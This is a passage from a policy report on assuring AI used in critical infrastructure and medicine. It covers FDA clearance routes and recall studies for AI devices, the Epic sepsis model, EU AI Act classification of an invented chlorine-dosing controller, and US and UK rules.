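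One system tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. Four employees told the researchers that managers had been eager to show activity in AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. They also said the team had not consulted users properly, and one described "building something that no one was asking for". The other system was designed to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. Three successive teams had worked on it, and some of the seven people interviewed struggled to answer questions about earlier stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors should start early, before staff leave and while mistakes are easier to fix.

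They also interviewed six experts, most of whom thought the process sound and usable. One expert could not imagine any organisation that he or she had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Others mentioned the cost, and one found the process less suitable for general-purpose systems.

The trial shows that interviews can uncover problems in how an organisation builds AI. It provides little evidence on whether outsiders can judge a system's safety, because the researchers did not collect the systems' data or performance results. The process has a grade for inadequate access, and a strict assessor might have given it to both systems. Kim and colleagues also used the first system to develop their grading scale, so its assessment was not an independent test of the scale. They call their evidence exploratory. Part of the funding came from PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.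 Neither system was part of critical infrastructure, where an assessor would also need to inspect equipment.

### When the supplier holds the evidence

techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, published in late 2026, deals with energy, water, transport and other essential services in Britain. It notes that most operators buy AI rather than build it, and recommends using the purchase as a point at which to check the system. It also calls for continuous monitoring and for clarity about who within an operator is responsible for AI risk. One of its requests to government is a map of where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it, which suggests that no complete map exists.

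techUK is a trade body for technology companies, so its members stand to gain if infrastructure operators buy more AI or more assurance. It also leads the industry advisory group for the government's assurance plan, as the title of techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* indicates. The paper draws on a roundtable, a conference and interviews with members. Its preference for existing sector regulators over a new AI law may be right, but it is also convenient for its members. The advice to check before buying is easier to accept, because it would create work for suppliers as well as sales.

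An operator that buys AI depends on its supplier for evidence, because the supplier has the training data, the results of failed tests and the reports from other customers. CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found the same problem in national security. Government bodies often understood the technology less well than their suppliers did, suppliers had too little incentive to be open, and nobody had settled who should do which checks. *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* (CETaS, 2024) proposes a "system card", a standard form that suppliers and government fill in with evidence, and contracts that require suppliers to share the necessary information. The buyer would still need staff who can judge whether that evidence is good enough.

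The invented utility has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It could ask for:

- a description of the training data by river and season
- all test results, including failures
- the errors the vendor already knows about, including those at other plants
- notice of every change to the model, with new test results
- permission for an outside assessor to inspect the model and data in confidence

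techUK suggests that suppliers could reuse evidence to save themselves and their customers money. This would work for part of the chlorine case. If 100 utilities bought the same guard, one good set of bench tests could serve them all. The evidence about chlorine demand, delay and sensor error would have to come from each plant.

If the vendor refuses to share its evidence, the utility can still make a case for the residual limits, because that case relies on the guard and on measurements its own staff can take. But the utility would have no good evidence that the learned controller is worth using instead of a pump set permanently to 3.0.

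## What has approval before sale achieved for medical AI?

The invented utility has to judge most of the vendor's evidence itself, but a hospital that buys AI can often rely on a regulator's review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed AI-based medical devices before sale since 1995. No other critical sector has such a long record of reviewing AI before sale, so medicine is the best place to see what such review achieves.

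In September 2026 the FDA's public list contained 1,614 AI devices, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that the agency authorised fewer than two a year on average up to 2014, but 331 in 2025. The true total is probably higher because, as the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains, staff find entries mainly by searching public documents for AI terms.

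### Three routes to market

| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law | Devices similar to one already on sale, called the predicate | "Substantial equivalence" to the predicate |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate | That the device itself is safe and effective for its stated use |
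| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical trials |

Strictly speaking, the FDA "approves" only devices on the third route. Nearly all AI devices have come through 510(k), which does not require a prospective study (one that follows new patients instead of re-analysing old records).

A De Novo device can serve as the predicate for later products, which can then serve as predicates themselves. In a hypothetical example, the first tool of its kind finds 90 per cent of tumours, and each successor counts as equivalent if its detection rate is at most 2 percentage points below its predicate's. The fifth successor could then find only 80 per cent, even though each tool counted as equivalent to its predicate.

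The public evidence for these devices is often limited. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that makers had reported a clinical performance study for about half of the devices by the time of authorisation. The documents for a quarter of the devices explicitly recorded that there had been no such study. Most of the studies were retrospective, and only 2 per cent were randomised trials.

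In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices cleared by the FDA to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials the main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, and in only 3 it was an outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. A tool can find more small tumours without helping anyone live longer. The count of 34 is probably too low, since the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that a summary left out. The FDA also sees data that it doesn't publish, but a hospital can't use that data to decide whether a tool is worth buying.

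### What a maker may change without asking again

A maker normally must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for developers of machine-learning models, who may want to retrain them every few months. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to accept a predetermined change control plan, which the maker includes in its submission for the device. In the plan, the maker lists the intended changes, describes how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission, as long as they pass the tests.

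A hypothetical maker's software flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model on images from new X-ray machines. Each new version must find at least 95 per cent of the collapsed lungs in a test set of 200 and raise no more false alarms than the old version. The maker would still need a new submission to extend the software to children or to tumour detection.

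A version that really finds only 93 per cent of collapsed lungs has about a 1 in 6 chance of passing the first test by luck. If the maker tries four such versions, each on 200 fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about a half. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires a final test on cases the maker has never used. The invented water utility could put a similar plan in its contract, allowing the vendor to retrain the controller on new storms but not to extend it to a second river.

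### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. A year later it relaxed its policy on decision-support software, which advises health professionals. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for certain programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that it made this change without first asking for public comment.

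In September 2026, the list of authorised devices contained no generative AI, such as a chatbot built on a language model. The FDA had published a discussion paper on such devices the month before. According to the paper, the agency is considering rating a device's risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that calculates a risk score would rank low for independence, and one that prescribes medicine by itself would rank high. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper does not set policy.

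Testers can't try every question a patient might ask a chatbot. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA paper that instead sets out two stages of testing, based on how doctors qualify. The maker would first test the device's medical knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then confirm that it works in realistic conditions, which could mean anything from a test on old patient data to a randomised trial. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

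FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the agency's announcement log, lists two further developments. In June 2026 the FDA published a classification for radiology measurement software "With Predetermined Change Control Plan", which makes such a plan part of the device type's definition. A September notice concerned exempting radiology software that detects disease or sorts urgent cases from the 510(k) requirement. An exemption would end pre-market review for some of the most common kinds of medical AI.

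### Do devices without clinical studies fail more often?

If review before sale works, few authorised devices should need correcting later. Researchers have tested this using recalls, which in the United States include repairs and software fixes as well as removals from the market. The main studies are *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Both are retrospective analyses of public records, and their samples overlap heavily.

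| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of 182 recall events came within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices had a recall within 458 days |
| Link to missing clinical evidence | Odds of a recall 2.8 times as high without validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one; the link is weak after adjustment |

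Recalls of medical AI devices are uncommon but tend to come early. The share of recalls that came within the first year was about twice that for 510(k) devices in general, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the clearance process may therefore overlook early failures. They propose requiring prospective tests, or making clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

The link between recalls and missing validation is less certain than Lee and colleagues' figure suggests. They adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance, but not for whether the product included equipment. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combine software with equipment, but only 2.1 per cent of standalone software. A scanner can overheat or break, which a clinical study of its algorithm would not prevent. After adjusting for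 equipment and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device without a clinical study has a 4.9 per cent chance of a recall within a year, against 3.7 per cent for one with a study. The 95 per cent intervals are about 2 to 17 per cent and 1 to 13 per cent, so the data are compatible with no difference.

Lee and colleagues' strongest result is that companies listed on a stock exchange made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. They suspect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Another possible reason is that large companies have more customers, so faults in their devices are more likely to be discovered.

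### What reports after sale record

A recall depends on somebody noticing a problem. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse-event reports and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. They found no reports for 826 of the 903 devices. Some of these devices may work well, and a search by name can miss reports, but makers still recalled 22 of the 826, about half of all the recalled devices.

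For the other 77 devices, the most common problems involved software (38 devices), usage (31) and wrong or unexpected output (26). Usage problems include staff using a product in ways its maker did not intend. Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with usage problems. A laboratory test of the algorithm would be unlikely to reveal these problems, because they depend on the hospital and its staff.

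Ren and colleagues also found more recalls among devices with a European safety notice. But a notice may concern the same correction that the FDA records as a recall, which weakens the evidence that notices give early warning. The lack of reports about most devices is a reason for caution over the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale, because monitoring can make up for weaker evidence only if it catches the failures.

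### The Epic sepsis model

Some influential medical AI never went through FDA review. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals came to use it, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, from studies at three sites. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined later results from outside researchers, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The model therefore did about as well as Epic claimed in some places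 and no better than guessing in others.

In the best-known outside test, published in 2021, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. If 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, only 23 of the 180 patients it flags have the condition.

Epic could supply the model without FDA clearance because it treated the model as decision support. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software from FDA regulation if it meets four conditions, according to Mondaq. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must support a professional's decision, and it must let that professional independently review the basis for its advice. Whether the sepsis model met the last condition is open to question, since its workings were proprietary. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said it considers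 software that raises an alarm about a condition such as sepsis to be a medical device.

Epic has since built a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, a real improvement. But the study also reports a low share of genuine alerts, so most may still be false, along with a heavy alert burden and large differences between institutions. It recommends that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

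FDA review would have stopped the first version of Epic's model only if the agency had asked for results from hospitals that took no part in development. Epic had favourable results from three sites, and the FDA has cleared many devices with no more public evidence than that. Outside researchers found the problem by collecting such results, years after hospitals had started to use the model.

### An "FDA for AI"?

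Outside medicine, most AI products in the United States need no approval before sale. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to the US Senate that the government create an agency to license the most capable models.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines what an AI regulator could learn from drug regulation. It mainly argues that requiring approval before sale gives companies an incentive to test their products. A drug company can't sell a medicine until the FDA approves it, so the company pays for trials it might otherwise skip. It must show that the drug works and is reasonably safe. The law professor Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Fines are a weaker incentive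 because a rich technology company can treat them as a business expense. The regulator also has less power over a product once it is on sale.

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications but fits general-purpose models badly. It does not say whether the United States should create a new agency. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more ambitious and applies lessons from the FDA to general-purpose models. The paper proposes requiring developers to prove their models are safe and having regulators check the models at several points before and after release.

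Experience with AI devices only partly supports the argument about incentives. Makers have produced the evidence that the FDA requires, but under 510(k) this has seldom included proof that patients benefit. A new agency that copied 510(k) would probably get many accuracy tests and few studies of real use. The vendor of a chlorine controller might have to show only that the controller resembles one already approved for another river.

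The medical record therefore best supports the objection to approval by similarity. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that this route passes gaps in the evidence from one generation of devices to the next. The objection doesn't extend to all pre-market review, because the De Novo route and premarket approval both require evidence about the product itself.

The record also supports the objection that a regulator can't easily review a product with no single use. Khlaaf makes the same point about risk assessments, and the FDA's discussion paper acknowledges that the intended use of generative AI is hard to confine. A general-purpose model becomes easier to review once a maker builds it into a product with one purpose. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced clearance for a tool that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, and Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from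 DeepHealth* (2026) says the tool uses a foundation model, another name for a general-purpose model. The clearance covers only that task, not anything else the model can do.

Critics also worry about cost and delay. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing for algorithms a recipe for "technological stagnation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for the evidence, but delay does have drawbacks.

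How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how often review catches bad products. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine new tools would each prevent 10 deaths a year and a tenth would cause 200 deaths before hospitals withdrew it. If review holds all ten back for a year, 90 people die whom the good tools would have saved. The delay is worthwhile if review has more than a 45 per cent chance of stopping the bad tool. Nobody can work out this chance from the recall studies, because they cover only devices that passed review, and the FDA doesn't normally publish submissions it rejects.

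The growth in authorisations shows that review has not stopped medical AI. Review also does not seem to have kept out newcomers, since GigHz reports that 502 of the 740 companies on the list have only one AI device. But most of them used the lightest route, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen if every product needed a clinical trial.

The evidence on regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to interpret. The AI Now Institute points out that companies' fees help pay for FDA reviews, that the agency has to account for its budget to those companies, and that staff move between the agency and the industry. These are good reasons to fund a new regulator differently, but they don't show that capture explains the weak evidence for AI devices, because Congress wrote both the 510(k) standard and the exemption for decision support.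 The January 2026 loosening followed the Trump administration's promise to deregulate AI, so a regulator with independent funding might have faced much the same pressure.

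## What does the law require in energy, water and transport?

Operators rarely need approval similar to FDA clearance before installing AI in a waterworks or on a power grid. The European Union has passed requirements that vendors will have to meet before they sell certain systems. The United States and Britain rely mostly on voluntary guidance and on sector regulators, who apply existing rules to whatever equipment a company uses. The legal duties of the invented utility and its vendor therefore depend on the country where the utility operates.

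### When is AI a "safety component" in the EU?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III, point 2). Trains, aircraft and cars come under a different part of the Act, on regulated products. Most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly, and lawmakers are expected to write matching requirements into each product's own legislation, such as the rules for aviation.

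An amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property
- its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose

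The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, convenience and quality control, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the second route brings in systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

The European Commission reads point 2 more narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 a system falls under point 2 only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The operator must also be a "critical entity", which governments designate under a separate EU directive on resilience. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice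 can settle what the Act means.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, counts an AI pressure sensor for drinking water and a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. It excludes a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance and one that warns grid operators of a coming outage. Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. AI that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on stability or shutdowns, but not if it finds them for an operator to check, and a vendor could describe the same product either way.

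### Is the chlorine controller high-risk?

In the first phase, when the controller only recommends doses, it probably isn't. The Commission leaves out several tools because they only inform a human operator's decision. This assumes the operator stays attentive, and an earlier section gave reasons to doubt that they will after several hundred good recommendations.

In the second phase, the controller would qualify because its failure could result in a bad dose that makes people ill. It would qualify even if the vendor said its purpose was optimisation, to save chlorine.

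One of the vendor's two better arguments is that a dosing controller is not a safety component because it runs the process itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* reproduces the Act's explanation of point 2, which describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a fire alarm. But a recital only helps to interpret the law, and the definition lawmakers adopted in 2026 does not require that the infrastructure be able to function without the system.

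The other argument is that the guard and the limiter would stop a bad dose. The Commission left out the gas-pipeline tool partly because existing safety systems keep working independently of it. If an authority accepted this argument for the chlorine controller, the AI Act would cover neither the controller, because it has a guard, nor the guard, because it contains no AI. That would reward a sensible design, but the Act would not require anyone to show that the guard works, and a faulty outlet sensor can defeat it. A cautious vendor would treat the controller as high-risk.

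On the Commission's reading, the Act would also cover the controller if the buyer is a large utility that its government has designated as critical, but not if a small utility buys the same product. McCann FitzGerald add that operators need not tell vendors whether they are designated, because they can ask for high-risk compliance in the purchasing documents.

Moving from the first phase to the second can also shift the vendor's duties to the utility. Suppose the vendor sells the controller for advice only, and the utility later connects it to the pump. Under the AI Act, a buyer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of the provider, the Act's term for the vendor. The Omnibus then requires the original vendor to hand over its documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. But the vendor is exempt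 if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system. A sentence to that effect in the manual could leave the utility responsible for a model it can't inspect, so the utility should settle the terms for the second phase in the original contract.

### What must the vendor show?

The table applies the AI Act's main requirements to the controller.

| Subject | What the Act asks for | What the vendor might supply |
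|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Foreseeable risks identified and reduced, with tests against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | The hazard analysis, and limits for the residual set before the storm tests |
| Data | Relevant and representative data for the place of use, as complete and free of errors as possible | Records of storms on a comparable river |
| Accuracy and robustness | An "appropriate" level throughout the system's life, with the accuracy stated in the instructions | Errors in dose, with storms counted separately, and results with jammed sensors |
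| Human oversight | People able to understand, override and stop the system, and aware that they may trust it too much | A switch to the constant dose, and training that includes the daily hand test |
| Records | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Test reports, and a log of proposed and delivered doses |

The vendor also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and correction. None of these requirements includes a number, so the vendor decides what accuracy is appropriate and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A private company therefore makes the decision that Starr wanted the public to make for nuclear power.

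*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the requirements into specific checks. These are either tests, which measure how a system behaves, or controls, which confirm that a procedure or feature exists. Five of the seven checks for robustness and safety are tests, including stress testing and deliberately injected faults. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, so an assessor could confirm that the chlorine controller has a manual override and still not know whether operators notice a bad dose. The utility could find out by inserting 20 bad recommendations, as described earlier.

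The Act also exempts systems under point 2 from the fundamental-rights assessment that public bodies must carry out before using most other high-risk systems. The utility therefore has no specific duty under the Act to compare chlorine levels in the near and far districts.

### Who checks the vendor, and what must it report?

In a conformity assessment, a product's maker or an outside body shows that the product meets legal requirements. For infrastructure, the vendor does this alone. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can require an outside assessor. The chlorine vendor would review its own evidence, sign a declaration and register the product with the national authorities. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, can demand the documents later.

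If the vendor substantially modifies the controller, it must repeat the assessment. For a system that keeps learning in use, the AI Act exempts changes that the vendor planned and documented in the original assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that for infrastructure no regulator has to agree to the plan first.

After the sale, the vendor must follow a written plan to collect data on how the controller performs throughout its life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for such plans. The utility must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff and keep the logs for at least six months. If the utility has reason to think the controller is dangerous, it must stop using the controller and tell the vendor and the authority.

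Vendors must also report serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They generally have 15 days after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of that kind. A vendor would have to report an overdose that put customers in hospital, but not if the limiter had blocked the dose, because that would not meet the definition.

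Near misses therefore go unreported unless a contract requires it, and the legal reports alone would contain very little to learn from.

A vendor that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a chlorine vendor in that category with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000.

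### Which date applies?

The Omnibus postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The lawmakers gave late standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the duties. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that translates the law into detailed requirements. If a vendor follows one, authorities presume that the vendor meets the part of the law the standard covers. Buscemi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the responsible European committee was still working on the standards, and in July 2026 the Omnibus still referred to delays. The new date is fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. A vendor would then have to defend its own interpretation of "appropriate" accuracy.

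Many products will be exempt from the duties for years. The Act covers a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. The Omnibus clarifies that one unit on the market before then is enough to exempt all units of the same type and model. If the invented vendor installs its first controller in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to private utilities in 2035 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. This deadline could matter a great deal for water, since many European waterworks belong to local governments, though a municipally owned company may not count as a public authority.

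The exemption gives vendors a reason not to change an old design. A learned controller may need retraining when the river changes, but it isn't clear how much retraining would count as a significant change of design. To avoid that question, a vendor could put off an update that would make the water safer.

### The United States

Federal rules for these sectors mostly regulate results, whether or not a company uses AI. Drinking-water rules, for example, do not allow a plant that treats river water to let the disinfectant residual entering its pipes stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. If the controller left the residual at 0.1 during a long storm, the utility would break the rule, just as it would if a careless operator had done so. The upper limit is an annual average of 4.0, so the residual of 2.8 that remained after the storm would be legal.

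Electricity has stricter rules on how companies run their equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and a federal commission approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards largely exclude local distribution networks, and they were not written for machine-learning models. At the most important control centres, for instance, a company must test a software change before installing it, but the test has to show only that the security controls still work. A new forecasting model could pass and still predict the next day's demand badly.

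In road transport, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall afterwards.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 directly addresses AI-controlled infrastructure, though its main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. Anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's AI framework or a comparable one. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, so the invented utility could switch on the controller before describing its risks. The act does not provide for any inspection of the policy.

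The rest is voluntary. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the December 2025 guidance that earlier sections have drawn on. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain wrote it. They set out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
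2. Consider whether AI suits the plant, including the business case, the data and the vendor's role.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with continuous testing.
4. Build in oversight and fail-safe measures, and include AI in plans for responding to incidents.

The agencies "encourage" operators to act on the principles, but ignoring them does not in itself break any rule. The agencies also warn that some regulations may require a full record of how an AI system reached its decisions, which can be difficult to produce.

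NIST is preparing more detailed advice in the form of a profile, a version of its AI framework adapted to critical infrastructure. The profile, announced in an April 2026 concept note by Sheh and Stanley, should help operators choose ways to manage risk and tell developers and suppliers what they need. The note's examples include a plant-monitoring system that detects when conditions leave the range in which engineers verified the system, and an optimiser that keeps working at reduced performance in bad conditions and alerts a supervisor. The chlorine utility could copy requirements like these into its contract.

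According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the concept note was still the latest document on the infrastructure profile in June 2026, and NIST is revising the framework itself. A Montana operator must therefore consider a framework that is changing, without the infrastructure profile that would help most. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes a separate NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity, which covers uses such as balancing loads on a power grid.

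Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) also mentions infrastructure, but mainly as something to defend against attackers. President Trump signed it in June 2026. It tells CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse where government and companies work together to find and fix software flaws.

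For the most capable models, the order creates a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. It bars using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It also calls for public criteria for choosing the partners, which may include infrastructure companies. Even with those changes, the scheme would not test whether a chlorine controller gives the right dose.

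### Britain

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's. Since 2023, the government has asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles to AI in their own sectors, including safety and accountability. Ofgem, the energy regulator, published good-practice guidance on AI in 2025. In England and Wales, a company that supplies water unfit for people to drink commits an offence, whether a person or an AI system made the mistake. The Drinking Water Inspectorate can investigate and prosecute.

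General safety law also requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. A utility that installed the learned controller without a limiter might have to explain why fitting such a cheap device was not reasonably practicable.

Self-driving vehicles are an exception to this reliance on older rules. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can operate as self-driving, and the standard is that it be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Parliament chose the kind of human benchmark that Khlaaf and Myers West reject, although a careful driver is a stricter standard than an average one.

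The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would strengthen the rules on the computer systems behind essential services. As introduced, it would give operators 24 hours to send a first report of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a full one. It would also let regulators bring critical suppliers under the rules, which might include the controller's vendor if many utilities depended on it. The highest fines would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The bill concerns attacks on these systems and failures in them, so a controller that runs as designed but doses badly would probably fall outside it and still be governed mainly by water-quality law.

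### Binding duties or flexible guidance?

Rare failures are a good argument for duties before sale. If a controller grossly overdoses the water once in 50 years, a regulator that checks only the water will see nothing wrong until it happens. Only evidence about the design can give earlier warning, and the vendor holds most of it. A large utility might get that evidence by bargaining, but a small one may have to take what the vendor offers, and the people who drink the water can't bargain at all. Under the AI Act, every buyer of a high-risk system gets instructions that state its accuracy and known limits.

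Supporters of flexible guidance can point to the EU, which adopted detailed duties in 2024 and postponed them two years later, partly because the standards explaining how to comply were unfinished. A legal category also encourages vendors to argue about whether their products belong in it. The hypothetical vendor has reason to call its product an adviser or an optimiser, though neither label makes the water safer. The allied agencies' guidance doesn't depend on such a category, so it is as useful to a small utility in the first phase as to a designated one in the second. Executive Order 14409 claims more generally that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation, but gives no figures for the burden.

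Accident records cannot yet show whether binding rules work better than voluntary ones, because the EU's duties for infrastructure have not begun. The AI Act is binding, but it differs less from a voluntary scheme than it appears to, because it lets the infrastructure vendor choose its own thresholds and assess itself. An honest vendor will probably test more carefully because it has to write everything down, but a careless one may face no outside check until something goes wrong. The FDA's experience suggests that companies produce the evidence a regulator insists on and often little more.

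Binding rules make most sense for information that a single buyer can't easily obtain, such as test results, known faults and reports of near misses from other plants. Testing methods are still changing, so they fit better in guidance, which is easier to revise than regulation. The existing limits on chlorine in water are more useful than such rules or guidance, since they apply to every controller and operator. But the limits work only if someone also examines the rare failures that ordinary sampling will miss.

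| Rules | Who must act | Before or after deployment | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The vendor, and the operator during use | Both | The vendor before sale; a national authority afterwards | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US drinking-water rules | The utility | During use | State agencies and the federal environment agency | Daily fines |
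| US power-reliability standards | Companies on the high-voltage grid | Both | NERC and a federal commission | Over $1 million per violation per day |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | The operator | After | Nobody named | None named |
| Allied agencies' guidance | Nobody; operators may follow it | Both | Nobody | None |
| Drinking-water law in England and Wales | The water company | During use | The Drinking Water Inspectorate | An unlimited fine |
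| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Operators of essential services and some suppliers | Mainly during use | Sector regulators | £17 million or 4% of turnover |

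## Can general-purpose models and agents be validated for infrastructure?

The methods in earlier sections suit the hypothetical chlorine controller largely because it takes in six numbers and returns one. A large language model can take in and return any text, and an agent built on one can also act through software tools. Suppose a supplier offers the utility an assistant built on such a model. The first version answers operators' questions about manuals and alarms, and a later version also drafts maintenance orders and changes settings.

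### What changes with a language model

The utility can specify an intended use for the assistant, such as answering questions about manuals, but nothing in the model confines it to that use. An operator may ask whether a low-chlorine alarm is a sensor fault, and the assistant will answer.

The range of possible inputs is also far larger. The controller in the earlier count had a million input combinations, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word questions. Most of these are nonsense, but nobody knows how often operators will ask each of the sensible ones, so testers can't match their tests to real use as they can with river conditions.

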